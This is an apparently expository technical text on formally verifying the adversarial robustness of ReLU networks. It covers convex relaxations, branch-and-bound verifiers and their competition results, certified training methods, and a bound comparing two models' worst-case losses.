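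Katz, Barrett and colleagues proved in 2017 that the problem is NP-complete, so no known method avoids exponential growth in running time on every network. This is because ReLU networks can encode 3-SAT, a logic puzzle that asks whether some assignment of true and false satisfies every clause in a list. A typical clause is "a, or not b, or c". If true is 1, false is 0, and each variable can range from 0 to 1, the set of inputs is a maximum-norm ball of radius 0.5. When every variable is 0 or 1, the term ReLU(1 − (a + (1 − b) + c)) is 0 if the clause holds and 1 if it fails. The term a − ReLU(2a − 1) penalises fractional values, because it is 0 when a is 0 or 1 and positive in between. A network that adds all these terms outputs 0 somewhere in the ball exactly when the puzzle has a solution.

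NP-completeness concerns the hardest cases, and many puzzles of this kind are manageable. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports results on 100 networks that encode 3-SAT puzzles with up to 100 variables. Three verifiers solved all 100, and another solved 59.

Katz, Barrett and colleagues also built an exact verifier, *Reluplex* (2017), which extends the simplex method for linear programs. According to *Conv-Reluplex* (2026), the algorithm lets a ReLU's input and output be temporarily inconsistent, repairs the inconsistencies as it proceeds, and splits a ReLU into its two cases only when necessary. Katz, Barrett and colleagues tested it on the networks of ACAS Xu, a prototype system that advises aircraft on how to avoid collisions. These networks, with 5 inputs and 300 ReLUs each, were about ten times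 larger than those that earlier methods could analyse, but finding the smallest adversarial change to a single input could still take hours.

A relaxation avoids the search over cases by replacing the exact ReLU equation with weaker conditions that are easier to handle. The maximum under these conditions is an upper bound on the true maximum, and how loose it is depends on which values the conditions allow that the exact equation rules out.

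### Interval propagation

A small network shows where each relaxation loses accuracy:

f(x) = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) + ReLU(x₁ − x₂), with x₁ and x₂ both in [−1, 1]

Its true maximum is 2. f equals 2x₁ when both ReLUs are active, and x₁ + x₂ or x₁ − x₂ when only one is. None of these exceeds 2. Below, z₁ and z₂ are the inputs to the two ReLUs, and y₁ and y₂ are the outputs.

Interval propagation computes a lower and an upper limit for each neuron, layer by layer. For the upper limit of a weighted sum, it uses the upper limits of the inputs with positive weights and the lower limits of those with negative weights. A ReLU then replaces any negative limit with 0. Here this gives [−2, 2] for z₁ and z₂, [0, 2] for y₁ and y₂, and a bound of 4 on f. The product of the layers' maximum norms gives the same bound, since both layers have norm 2 and f is 0 at the centre of the ball.

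The method takes little more computation than running the network twice, but it doesn't account for the neurons sharing inputs. The bound of 4 requires y₁ and y₂ to both be 2, which is impossible because y₁ = 2 requires x₂ = 1 and y₂ = 2 requires x₂ = −1.

### Linear bounds for each neuron

Suppose that z, the input to an unstable ReLU, lies between a negative number l and a positive number u. The graph of the ReLU's output y against z is a line with a bend at 0. The triangle relaxation allows every point between this bent line and the straight line that joins its two ends:

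y ≥ 0, y ≥ z and y ≤ u(z − l) / (u − l)

This triangle is the smallest convex set that contains the bent line. Stable ReLUs need no relaxation because their graphs are straight. All the conditions are now linear, so a single linear program gives the bound.

In the example, l = −2 and u = 2, so y₁ ≤ z₁/2 + 1 and y₂ ≤ z₂/2 + 1. Adding the two gives

f ≤ (z₁ + z₂)/2 + 2 = x₁ + 2 ≤ 3

This is better than 4 because x₂ cancels out. The remaining error comes from the triangles. At x = (1, 0), both ReLUs receive 1 and return 1, but the relaxation allows each to return 1.5.

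For a deep network, even the linear programs take a lot of computation, because finding the best l and u takes two programs per neuron. Two methods from 2018, one by Wong and Kolter and one called CROWN, avoid the solver. They bound each ReLU with one straight line above and one below, then work backwards from the output. For an upper bound, they replace a neuron with its upper line if its weight is positive and with its lower line if its weight is negative. This leaves a linear expression in the previous layer, where they repeat the step. At the input, the expression has the form a·x + b, and its maximum over the ball is its value at the centre plus ε times the dual norm of a. In the example, this expression is x₁ + 2, so the bound is again 3.

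The line y = αz lies below the ReLU for any slope α from 0 to 1, and the choice of slope affects how tight the bound is. With α = 1/2 for both neurons, the lower bound on f is the minimum of x₁, which is −1. With α = 0, the bound is 0, which is the true minimum of f. CROWN chooses each slope from l and u, and a later version, α-CROWN, improves the slopes by gradient ascent. Every slope from 0 to 1 gives a valid bound, so the ascent can stop at any time.

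### Semidefinite relaxations

In 2018 Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang proposed a relaxation that keeps track of products between neurons. A ReLU with input z and output y satisfies y ≥ 0, y ≥ z and y(y − z) = 0, where the last condition means that y is either 0 or z. Let v be the vector containing the constant 1, the network's inputs and the ReLU outputs. The ReLU conditions are linear in the entries of the matrix of all products of two entries of v. Requiring a matrix to consist of products from a single vector is the hard part, so the relaxation requires only that it be positive semidefinite, which every such matrix of products is.

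For the example, the bound follows from a short calculation. Let s = y₁ + y₂ and d = y₁ − y₂. Adding the two conditions y₁² = y₁z₁ and y₂² = y₂z₂ and completing the squares gives

(s − x₁)² + (d − x₂)² = x₁² + x₂² ≤ 2

So s − x₁ is at most √2, and f = s is at most 1 + √2, about 2.41. The same argument works for the matrix entries, and one matrix attains this value. Its entry for x₂ is 0 but its entry for the square of x₂ is 1, which is impossible for a real number. The semidefinite relaxation is tighter than the triangle here, but *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks*, by Salman, Yang and colleagues, notes that the triangle can be tighter, for instance when a layer has only one neuron.

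A further condition can tighten the semidefinite bound. The differences y₁ − z₁ and y₂ − z₂ are never negative, so their product cannot be negative, but in the matrix that attains 2.41 this product is −0.21. *$(\text{DNN})^2$* (Rosen, 2026) uses a doubly non-negative relaxation, which requires such products to be non-negative. In the paper's experiments, its bounds are consistently tighter than those of the standard semidefinite relaxation and often exact.

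The main obstacle is the size of the matrix, which has a row for every neuron. Rosen therefore searches over a compact factorised form of it. This search could stop below the relaxation's true maximum, and the result would not be a sound bound, so the method includes a procedure that tries to prove the search has reached the maximum.

### From score differences to worst-case cross-entropy

To bound a classifier's loss, one bounds the difference s_k − s_y for each wrong class k, where s_y is the score of the right class. It is best to subtract the scores inside the network, by merging the subtraction with the last layer. Otherwise one score may take its upper limit while the other takes its lower limit, although no input produces both. If u_k is an upper bound on s_k − s_y over the ball, then

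W_f(x) ≤ ln(1 + the sum of exp(u_k) over all wrong classes k)

because cross-entropy rises with each of these differences. With more than two classes, this adds some slack of its own, since each difference may reach its maximum at a different input.

Suppose the example network is part of a two-class model in which the wrong class's score minus the right class's score is f(x) − 2.5. The loss at the centre of the ball is 0.08. The model classifies every point in the ball correctly because f never exceeds 2, but to prove this, a verifier needs an upper bound on f below 2.5, or equivalently an upper bound on the loss below ln 2 (about 0.693).

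| Method | Upper bound on f | Upper bound on worst-case cross-entropy | Certified? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interval propagation | 4 | 1.70 | no |
| Triangle relaxation or CROWN | 3 | 0.97 | no |
| Semidefinite relaxation | 2.41 | 0.65 | yes |
| True value | 2 | 0.47 | yes |

### The convex relaxation barrier

By 2019 there were many methods based on linear bounds, and it was unclear whether better ones would bring certificates close to the true worst case. Salman and colleagues proved that all methods that relax each ReLU separately, using only its own input z and output y, share a limit. None can do better than the linear program with the triangle for every ReLU, because the triangle is the smallest convex set containing every pair (z, y) that the ReLU can produce. They also proved that taking the dual of the original problem, with its exact ReLU equations, leads to the same limit.

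They then measured how far this limit is from the true worst case. To do this, they solved linear programs for the limits of every hidden neuron as well as the output, on a cluster of 1,000 machines. The experiments took more than 22 CPU-years. The table gives results on handwritten digits for a network with two hidden layers of 100 neurons, with perturbations measured in the maximum norm. Robust error is the share of test images on which some perturbation in the ball causes a mistake. An exact solver, limited to an hour per problem, provided the range that contains the true robust error.

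| Training | ε | Range from the exact solver | Upper bound, best triangle relaxation | Upper bound, Wong and Kolter's fast method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.03 | 20.4–48.7% | 65.7% | 75.9% |
| Adversarial | 0.1 | 16.3–34.4% | 61.6% | 71.3% |
| On Wong and Kolter's bound | 0.1 | 14.5% | 17.2% | 18.3% |

For the adversarially trained network, replacing the fast method with the best possible one lowered the upper bound by about 10 percentage points, but the bound was still at least 27 points above the true error. Most of the looseness therefore came from the triangles, and better ways of solving the same linear program could not remove it.

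Salman and colleagues compared certified radii with the radii at which PGD succeeded, and found that the two differed by a factor of 1.5 to 2 on CIFAR-10. They tested only ten images per dataset, and part of the gap may come from PGD missing closer adversarial examples.

The barrier matters much less for the network in the last row. Training on a relaxation's bound tends to produce networks on which that relaxation is accurate. Salman and colleagues therefore caution that the barrier need not prevent progress in training certifiable networks.

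### Constraints that cross the barrier

The proof of the barrier assumes that each ReLU is relaxed on its own and in terms of z alone. Dropping either assumption makes the example exact.

*The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* (2020) still treats one ReLU at a time, but relaxes its output in terms of the separate inputs to the sum z. In the example, x₁ is at most 1, so y₁ ≤ 1 + x₂ and y₂ ≤ 1 − x₂. Adding these gives f ≤ 2. The triangle relaxation cannot express either constraint because it uses only the sums x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂. A fast propagation method using such constraints achieved better results than the best possible method limited by the barrier.

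Multi-neuron relaxations instead treat several ReLUs in a layer together, as *Expressivity of ReLU-Networks under Convex Relaxations* (2023) describes. They use the smallest convex set containing the group's joint inputs and outputs. In the example, |z₁| + |z₂| is never more than 2, so every point in the joint set satisfies y₁ + y₂ ≤ 2, which is the exact bound.

Could a sufficiently powerful relaxation of this kind always be exact? Mao, Zhang and Vechev (2024), in *Expressiveness of Multi-Neuron Convex Relaxations in Neural Network Certification*, prove that it could not, even if it treats every neuron in a layer together. Their counterexample has two inputs in [−1, 1] and computes

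u₁ = ReLU(−x₁ − 1.5x₂ − 0.5) and u₂ = ReLU(−x₁ + 1.5x₂ − 0.5)

Further ReLUs then compute |u₁ − 1| + |u₂ − 1|, whose true minimum is 1. The network can produce the pairs (2, 0) and (0, 2) for (u₁, u₂), so any convex set that contains all possible pairs also contains the midpoint of these two, (1, 1). The expression is 0 at that point, although no input produces it, so the relaxation's lower bound is at most 0. Larger weights in the last layer can make the gap between this bound and the true minimum arbitrarily large.

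A relaxation can also cover several consecutive layers at once. One that covers the entire network can be exact, but it is then as hard to compute as the original problem. Mao and colleagues prove that covering any fixed fraction of the layers below 100% is not enough to guarantee exactness. They separate the two parts of the counterexample with layers that pass their inputs on unchanged, adding more until no group of layers covered together reaches both parts. They call this limit the universal convex barrier, and they checked their proofs with the proof assistant Lean.

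The error also depends on how a network computes its function. Mao and colleagues consider the larger of two numbers in [0, 1], written as x₂ + ReLU(x₁ − x₂). Its true maximum is 1, but the triangle relaxation gives 1.5. According to Mao and colleagues, *Expressivity of ReLU-Networks under Convex Relaxations* showed that the triangle relaxation is inexact for every ReLU network that computes this function. A multi-neuron relaxation is exact for the formula above. More generally, Mao and colleagues prove that any ReLU network can be rewritten so that such a relaxation becomes exact. But the rewriting uses the exact bounds the verifier is meant to compute, so the theorem shows what multi-neuron relaxations can express without providing a practical method.

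### Branch and bound

Branch and bound finds exact answers by splitting the problem into cases, and uses relaxations to avoid examining most of them. It first computes a bound for the whole ball. If that bound is too loose to answer the question, the method picks an unstable ReLU and treats z ≥ 0 and z ≤ 0 separately. In each case that ReLU is linear and needs no relaxation. The overall bound is the worst bound among the cases, and any case whose bound is already good enough is not split further.

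In the example, the triangle bound of 3 is too loose to certify the two-class model. Splitting on z₁ gives two cases:

- If z₁ ≤ 0, then y₁ = 0 and y₂ ≤ (x₁ − x₂)/2 + 1, so f ≤ 2. This case is settled.
- If z₁ ≥ 0, then y₁ = x₁ + x₂, and the bound is 3x₁/2 + x₂/2 + 1, which still reaches 3.

The first split did not improve the overall bound. Splitting the second case on z₂ gives f = 2x₁ if z₂ ≥ 0 and f = x₁ + x₂ if z₂ ≤ 0. Both are at most 2, so the overall bound is now exact. Splitting on every unstable ReLU is impossible in a network with thousands of them, so success depends on whether the bounds settle most cases after a few splits.

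The leading implementation is α,β-CROWN, which runs on graphics processors. It tunes the slopes of the lower lines as in α-CROWN. A companion method, β-CROWN, adds conditions such as z₁ ≤ 0 to the backward pass, so that each case's bound applies only to the inputs in that case. The program also adds cutting planes, which are extra linear constraints that remove impossible points from a relaxation. *Clip-and-Verify*, by Zhou, Chavez and colleagues, presents a recent addition that uses linear constraints to cut away parts of the domain. According to Kaulen and colleagues, this can reduce both problem size and running time by more than half when verifying that neural controllers are stable.

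Stronger relaxations should reduce the number of cases. Mao and colleagues prove that, in the worst order of splitting, branch and bound never needs more cases with the strongest layer-by-layer relaxation than with a single-neuron relaxation, and they give an example where it needs exponentially fewer. They note that existing branch-and-bound verifiers use single-neuron relaxations. Stronger relaxations would take longer to bound each case, so they would save time in practice only if they reduced the number of cases enough to compensate.

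### What current verifiers can settle

VNN-COMP, the neural network verification competition, has taken place every year since 2020, most recently in Lisbon (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*). The organisers run all verifiers on cloud machines of equal cost. In 2025 a verifier earned 10 points for a correct proof or a valid counterexample and lost 150 for a wrong answer.

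α,β-CROWN won in 2025, as it had in each of the four previous years. It settled 2,575 problems in the main track, 1,493 with proofs and 1,082 with counterexamples. The runner-up, NeuralSAT, settled 2,437. Kaulen and colleagues observe that the best programs have converged on the same approach, linear bound propagation on graphics processors combined with branch and bound. The table shows α,β-CROWN's results on five of the benchmarks.

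| Benchmark | Parameters | Proofs | Counterexamples | Unsettled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| CIFAR-100, residual networks | 2.5–3.8 million | 100 | 29 | 71 |
| Tiny-ImageNet, residual network | 3.6 million | 137 | 38 | 25 |
| CIFAR-10, vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 125 | 0 | 75 |
| ImageNet, VGG-16 | 138 million | 17 | 1 | 0 |

The original verification times on ACAS Xu ranged from seconds to days, and some runs never finished. In 2025, three verifiers settled all 186 problems with a limit of 116 seconds per problem.

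For the other networks, the number of parameters predicts difficulty poorly. VGG-16 is by far the largest, but some of its problems allow changes to only one pixel. The vision transformers are a thousand times smaller and much harder to verify, although their designers had simplified them to two or three layers. The maximum-norm radius for the transformers is 1/255, an eighth of the usual test radius on CIFAR-10, and the time limit is 100 seconds.

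These figures are shares of benchmark cases settled, not certified accuracies. The CIFAR-100, Tiny-ImageNet and transformer benchmarks leave out the images that a basic version of CROWN could already verify, so the share settled among ordinary test images would be higher. The transformer benchmark also excludes images on which a strong attack succeeded. But its networks were trained to be robust, and an ordinary network of the same size would probably be harder to certify.

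Another benchmark shows how much the results depend on a network's form. It uses a program called Relusplitter, which rewrites a network to have more unstable ReLUs without changing the function it computes or its true worst case. α,β-CROWN settled 78% of the benchmark's problems, and the next best verifier settled 35%.

Some of the verifiers also produced false proofs. One benchmark consists of 50 problems with counterexamples that ordinary attacks are unlikely to find. α,β-CROWN found counterexamples for all 50, but NeuralSAT reported proofs for 12 of them and a verifier called CORA for 18. On CIFAR-100, the verifier NNV reported proofs for 190 of the 200 problems. α,β-CROWN found counterexamples for 29 of the 200, so at least 19 of NNV's proofs must be wrong. One of NNV's methods gives only probabilistic guarantees.

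Rounding makes such errors harder to judge. The organisers found that some counterexamples violate the required property on one machine but not on another. Under their strictest check, they counted 5 incorrect results for NeuralSAT, 2 for CORA and none for NNV. When they allowed a tolerance of one millionth, the counts rose to 17 for NeuralSAT, 20 for CORA and 19 for NNV. α,β-CROWN had none under either check. Kaulen and colleagues eventually want to require every verifier to supply a proof with each claim that no counterexample exists.

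## From 2018: whether tighter bounds train better certified models

The bounds described so far apply to a finished network. Since 2018, researchers have also minimised such bounds during training to produce networks that are easier to certify, an approach called certified training. Surprisingly, interval propagation, the loosest of the common bounds, often trained better networks than tighter bounds did. Later experiments showed, however, that tighter bounds can help when the perturbation radius is small, and that the ranking of training methods also depends on the verifier that checks the finished network.

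### Minimising a bound

Ideally, robust training would minimise the average worst-case loss over the training data. Computing that loss exactly takes too long, so developers minimise a substitute. Adversarial training uses the loss that an attack reaches, which may be lower than the worst case. Certified training uses an upper bound, the verified loss (L_ver). For cross-entropy, L_ver is the bound from the previous section, computed from upper limits on the score differences. Each training step computes L_ver for a batch of inputs and adjusts the weights slightly to lower it. Because training on the full ball is unstable at first, developers start with a radius of 0 and increase it gradually.

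Training on a loose bound penalises a network for errors that no input in the ball causes. In the previous section's two-class example, the true worst-case loss was 0.47 and the interval bound was 1.70. Training on the interval bound would keep changing the weights to reduce it, although the model already classifies the whole ball correctly. These changes can lower clean accuracy, the share of unperturbed inputs that the model classifies correctly.

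Jovanović, Balunović and colleagues (2021), in *On the Paradox of Certified Training*, give a formal reason to prefer tight bounds. If a tighter relaxation certifies every input that a looser one certifies, on every network, then the best certified accuracy that any weights can achieve is at least as high with the tighter one. This is because the looser relaxation's best weights have at least the same certified accuracy under the tighter one. But the theorem is about the best weights that exist, which training may not find.

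### Loose bounds trained better networks

Jovanović and colleagues trained networks with five relaxations and certified each network with the relaxation used to train it. They measured each relaxation's tightness on an ordinarily trained network by plotting the share of images it certified at each radius and computing the area under the curve. The table gives this area, two properties explained below, and certified accuracies for convolutional networks. The certified accuracies are for a radius of 0.3 on the first two datasets and 8/255 on the others.

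| Relaxation | Tightness | Continuous | Low sensitivity | MNIST (digits) | FashionMNIST (clothes) | SVHN (house numbers) | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interval propagation | 0.73 | yes | yes | 86.8% | 52.0% | 28.9% | 29.0% |
| hBox | 1.76 | no | yes | 83.7% | 47.1% | 23.6% | 20.0% |
| CROWN-IBP (R) | 2.15 | no | no | 75.4% | 40.0% | 27.5% | 24.3% |
| DeepZ | 3.00 | yes | no | 69.8% | 34.0% | 24.5% | 22.8% |
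| CROWN | 3.36 | no | no | 70.2% | 31.5% | 23.4% | out of memory |

DeepZ is equivalent to Wong and Kolter's fast method. CROWN-IBP (R) uses intervals for the hidden neurons and CROWN for the output. hBox treats linear layers exactly and uses intervals only for unstable ReLUs, so it is provably tighter than interval propagation. This means some weights would give hBox at least the certified accuracy of interval propagation, but training did not produce them, so the problem must lie in the optimisation.

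### Jumps and sensitivity

Training follows the gradient of the bound with respect to the weights, and Jovanović and colleagues argue that tighter relaxations often make this gradient misleading. In their simplest example, the output is ReLU(z) + 1, where z = x + w, x lies in [−1, 1] and w is a learned parameter. For w between −1 and 1, the true minimum of the output is 1. CROWN chooses the lower line for the ReLU according to which limit of z is larger in absolute value. If w is at most 0, it chooses y = 0 and the lower bound is 1. If w is just above 0, it chooses y = z and the lower bound drops to w, which is almost 0.

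Suppose we train a model to raise this lower bound, starting from w = 0.01. The gradient is 1, so training increases w. A tiny decrease in w would have raised the bound from 0.01 to 1, but the gradient does not reflect this jump. Interval propagation gives the exact bound of 1 throughout this range.

Sensitivity measures how complicated the bound becomes when the first layer's weights move along a line. With interval propagation, the bound is piecewise linear in the distance moved. With DeepZ or CROWN, it is a ratio of polynomials. Jovanović and colleagues derive an upper limit on the degree of these polynomials, which is 60,000 for a network with three linear layers of 100 neurons. Functions of such high degree can have many local optima where gradient descent gets stuck. The actual degree may be lower, but measurements on trained networks also showed jumps and strongly curved bounds.

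To test the effect of jumps, Jovanović and colleagues deliberately loosened interval propagation. One version widened each interval before a ReLU by 1.5 on both sides, and networks trained with it certified 77.3% of MNIST images. Another was always tighter, because it widened the intervals by less than 1.5, but the amount of widening had jumps. With few jumps it reached 79.6%, but with a thousand times as many it reached only 11.3%, about the level of guessing. Tightness therefore helped until the jumps became too frequent. The researchers also tried to repair existing relaxations, but changes that removed jumps from CROWN made it looser, and no modified relaxation outperformed interval propagation.

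### Smaller boxes and blended losses

*Certified Training* kept the interval bounds but applied them to only part of the ball. Its method, SABR, first runs an attack to find an input with high loss. It then places a smaller box of radius λε around that input, moving the box inwards if necessary so that it stays within the ball:

L_SABR = the interval bound on the loss over the ball of radius λε around x′

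Here x′ is the attacked input, moved to within (1 − λ)ε of x. For example, if x = 0, ε = 0.1, λ = 0.2 and the attack finds 0.1, then x′ = 0.08 and the box is [0.06, 0.10]. Setting λ = 0 gives adversarial training, and λ = 1 gives ordinary interval training.

Shrinking the box reduces the interval error more than proportionally. For example, if a ReLU's input interval is centred at −1 and has radius 4, the output interval is [0, 3]. Halving the radius gives [0, 1], which is a third of the width. On CIFAR-10 at a maximum-norm radius of 2/255, SABR reached 62.8% certified accuracy and 79.2% clean accuracy, compared with 52.9% and 66.8% for interval training. At 8/255, certified accuracy barely changed, from 35.0% to 35.1%, while clean accuracy rose from 48.9% to 52.4%.

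De Palma, Bunel and colleagues (2023), in *Expressive Losses for Verified Robustness via Convex Combinations*, showed that simpler combinations work as well. They call a family of losses expressive if a parameter α moves it continuously upwards from the attack loss L_adv at α = 0 to the verified loss L_ver at α = 1. SABR qualifies, with λ as the parameter. They proposed three others, all using interval bounds:

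- MTL-IBP: (1 − α) · L_adv + α · L_ver
- Exp-IBP: L_adv^(1 − α) · L_ver^α
- CC-IBP: the cross-entropy of (1 − α) · d_adv + α · u, where d_adv contains the wrong classes' scores minus the right class's score at the attacked input, and u contains their upper bounds

In the two-class example, if the attack finds the true worst case, L_adv is 0.47 and L_ver is 1.70. With α = 0.1, the three losses are 0.60, 0.54 and 0.55.

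On TinyImageNet, which has 200 classes, MTL-IBP reached 26.1% certified and 37.6% clean accuracy at a radius of 1/255. The best earlier method had reached 22.2% certified and 29.0% clean. But when De Palma and colleagues tuned SABR carefully on the same data, it performed about as well as their own losses, which means much of the gain came from tuning.

They also tested whether a training loss closer to the true worst case gives a better model. They couldn't compute the exact worst case, so they estimated it by running branch and bound for 15 seconds on each score difference for 100 validation images. The models with the best balance of clean and worst-case loss were not always those whose training loss came closest to the branch-and-bound result. The best models' training loss was above that result at 2/255 and below it at 8/255. An accurate estimate of the worst case is therefore not necessarily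 the best training objective.

Recent work varies the attack term. Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026), in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, take an adversarially trained network as a teacher. Their loss, AD-CERT, is

(1 − α) · KL(teacher at x ‖ student at the attacked input) + α · L_ver

where KL measures how far the student's class probabilities are from the teacher's. Melis and colleagues report state-of-the-art certified accuracy on several benchmarks, and up to 5.4 percentage points more than when the student imitates the teacher's internal features instead.

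### Smoothing the objective

Instead of using less of a loose bound, Balauca, Müller and colleagues (2024), in *Gaussian Loss Smoothing Enables Certified Training with Tight Convex Relaxations*, tried to make tight bounds trainable. They replace the loss L at the weights θ with its average over random changes to the weights:

L_σ(θ) = the average of L(θ + e), where each entry of e is normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation σ

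They prove that, under mild conditions, this average has no jumps and has shallower local minima. But if σ is too large, smoothing also removes or shifts the minima that training should find.

Their first method, PGPE, estimates the slope of the smoothed loss from loss values at pairs of points, θ + e and θ − e. In the ReLU(x + w) + 1 example, with w = 0 and σ = 0.1, the smoothed lower bound has a slope of about −3.5, so raising the bound correctly decreases w. A second method, RGS, needs less computation and averages the ordinary gradients at nearby weights. In the example this average is 0.5, which still has the wrong sign. Balauca and colleagues acknowledge that RGS does not generally recover the smoothed gradient when the loss has jumps, so its success is weaker evidence that jumps were the problem.

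On a small three-layer network for CIFAR-10 at 2/255, training with CROWN gave 36.7% certified accuracy, against 37.7% for interval training. PGPE raised the CROWN result to 39.0%, and RGS raised it to 41.1%. On a larger five-layer network, CROWN with RGS reached 59.3%, against 56.4% for MTL-IBP. At 8/255, on a narrower five-layer network, CROWN with RGS reached 25.3%, against 29.1% for interval training. Starting from interval-trained weights raised the CROWN with RGS result to 29.3%.

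Computation limits both methods. Some PGPE runs took more than a week on eight graphics processors. RGS is up to 40 times faster, but CROWN itself takes too much computation for the seven-layer networks that achieve the best results.

### Which gains survive equal tuning

Most of these papers compared their results with published figures from networks that other teams had trained, tuned and verified differently. In *CTBENCH*, Mao, Balauca and Vechev (2024) instead trained the same seven-layer architecture with each of the main methods, tuned each method and used the same verifier throughout. They also fixed errors in how earlier code normalised the inputs to neurons.

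Even this comparison gave only one setting per method, although each method can trade clean accuracy for certified accuracy. In *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026) ran 300 trials of each method on each benchmark to find the best trade-offs. The table compares the *CTBENCH* results with those from the settings they chose for comparison. Here, CROWN-IBP can shift from the tighter CROWN-based bound to interval bounds during training.

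| Benchmark | Training | Clean / certified, Mao and colleagues | Clean / certified, Kaulen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Interval | 67.5% / 56.0% | 69.2% / 56.0% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | CROWN-IBP | 67.6% / 57.1% | 76.3% / 60.9% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | SABR | 77.9% / 63.6% | 80.2% / 64.4% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | MTL-IBP | 78.8% / 64.4% | 79.9% / 64.5% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Interval | 48.5% / 35.3% | 51.0% / 35.4% |
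| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | CROWN-IBP | 48.3% / 32.6% | 52.5% / 34.4% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | SABR | 52.7% / 35.3% | 56.1% / 34.3% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | MTL-IBP | 54.3% / 35.4% | 54.2% / 35.3% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Interval | 26.8% / 19.8% | 32.1% / 21.6% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | CROWN-IBP | 28.4% / 22.1% | 30.8% / 22.2% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | SABR | 30.6% / 21.0% | 42.1% / 27.4% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | MTL-IBP | 36.0% / 27.7% | 39.8% / 30.7% |

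SABR and MTL-IBP keep their gains at the two smaller radii. At 8/255, they lose their advantage in certified accuracy, and better tuning of interval training also narrows their lead in clean accuracy. Kaulen and colleagues found a setting for interval training that gives 52.6% clean and 35.1% certified accuracy, close to MTL-IBP on both measures.

The CROWN-IBP results are also a partial exception to the paradox. At 2/255, the tuned version outperforms interval training by about 5 percentage points in certified accuracy and 7 in clean accuracy. Kaulen and colleagues found that CROWN-IBP worked best at 2/255 when the tighter bound kept substantial weight until the end of training, whereas at 8/255 that weight had to fall almost to zero.

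A possible reason is that larger radii require stronger constraints on the weights. Mao and colleagues compared the size of interval bounds with that of nearly exact ones. At small radii, the networks with the highest certified accuracy were those with the least accurate interval bounds, so forcing the network to suit interval propagation was wasteful. At large radii, there was no clear relationship. Balauca and colleagues suspect that a large ball makes many more ReLUs unstable, so that a network without strong constraints becomes too hard to certify.

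Training for certification still lowers clean accuracy a lot. On CIFAR-10, an ordinarily trained network of the same design reached 91.3%. A network adversarially trained at 2/255 reached 88.7% and withstood attacks on 72.4% of images, but the verifier certified none of the first ten images within 1,000 seconds each. At 8/255, MTL-IBP's clean accuracy was 54.3%, compared with 78.7% for adversarial training.

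Even these figures are somewhat optimistic, because researchers in this field commonly tune on the test images. When Kaulen and colleagues tuned on separate validation images, the CIFAR-10 trade-offs were almost always worse.

### Tightness when certifying the finished network

A training loss does not have to be a sound bound, because certificates come from the verifier that checks the finished network. SABR and the blended losses can therefore underestimate the worst case during training without invalidating any certificate, but networks trained this way need a tighter verifier. *Certified Training* varied λ and checked the networks with interval propagation, CROWN-type bounds and a branch-and-bound verifier. At λ = 1, all three certified about the same share of images. As λ decreased, the share that interval propagation could certify fell quickly, while the branch-and-bound share rose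 at first and fell only when λ became very small.

The choice of verifier can reverse the ranking of training methods. Kaulen and colleagues retrained networks with published settings for CIFAR-10 at 2/255 and checked them with CROWN alone. Interval training reached 53.2% certified accuracy, and SABR reached 46.3%. In the original papers, which used stronger verification for SABR, SABR reached 62.8% and interval training 52.9%.

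Jovanović and colleagues certified each network with the relaxation used to train it, so weak verification might have contributed to the paradox. Balauca and colleagues checked all their networks with the same branch-and-bound verifier. On MNIST at a radius of 0.3, a three-layer network trained with CROWN still had lower certified accuracy than one trained on intervals (66.7% versus 77.2%). On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, however, a five-layer network trained with CROWN had higher certified accuracy (53.2% versus 45.4%), even without smoothing.

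Strong verification takes a lot of computing time. Kaulen and colleagues spent 1,311 hours verifying the selected MTL-IBP networks at 2/255 with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. Reducing the limit to 100 seconds cut this to 208 hours and left the best trade-offs unchanged. They argue that developers should train networks that take less time to verify instead of relying on longer verifier runs.

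## From 2018: comparing the worst-case losses of two models

The bounds so far each describe one network. Exact worst-case losses are rarely available for deep networks, so two networks usually can't be compared by subtracting one worst-case loss from the other. However, their worst-case losses never differ by more than the largest gap between their losses at the same input in the ball. Researchers in learning theory began to need this inequality after 2018, when they asked whether a low worst-case loss on training data carries over to new data. It also applies to attacks that transfer between models and to pruned networks.

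### The inequality and its proof

For any models f and g and any input x,

|W_f(x) − W_g(x)| ≤ the supremum of |L_f(x′) − L_g(x′)| over all x′ in the ball

To prove this, call the right-hand side G. At every x′ in the ball,

L_f(x′) ≤ L_g(x′) + G ≤ W_g(x) + G

The last expression doesn't depend on x′, so it also bounds the largest value of L_f in the ball, which gives W_f(x) ≤ W_g(x) + G. Swapping f and g gives W_g(x) ≤ W_f(x) + G, and the two bounds together give the inequality. The proof only requires that both worst-case losses be taken over the same set of inputs. It uses no property of neural networks, norms or cross-entropy.

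### One worst input is enough

The gap at a single input already suffices, if one picks the right input. Xiao, Fan and colleagues proved this in work first posted in 2022. Suppose f has the higher worst-case loss, and let x_f and x_g be worst inputs for f and g. Such inputs exist if the losses are continuous and the ball includes its boundary. Then

W_f(x) − W_g(x) = L_f(x_f) − L_g(x_g) ≤ L_f(x_f) − L_g(x_f)

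because g's loss at x_f cannot exceed its loss at its own worst input. Xiao, Fan and colleagues call x_f the intermediate adversarial example. The gap there is at most the largest gap in the ball, so this bound is never worse than the first one.

The input has to come from the model with the higher worst-case loss. Let the ball be the interval [−1, 1], with losses L_f(t) = 1 + t and L_g(t) = 1 − t². The worst-case losses are 2 and 1, so they differ by 1. But g's worst input is t = 0, where both losses are 1 and the gap is zero. The gap at x_g in fact gives a lower bound, since W_f(x) is at least L_f(x_g):

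L_f(x_g) − L_g(x_g) ≤ W_f(x) − W_g(x) ≤ L_f(x_f) − L_g(x_f)

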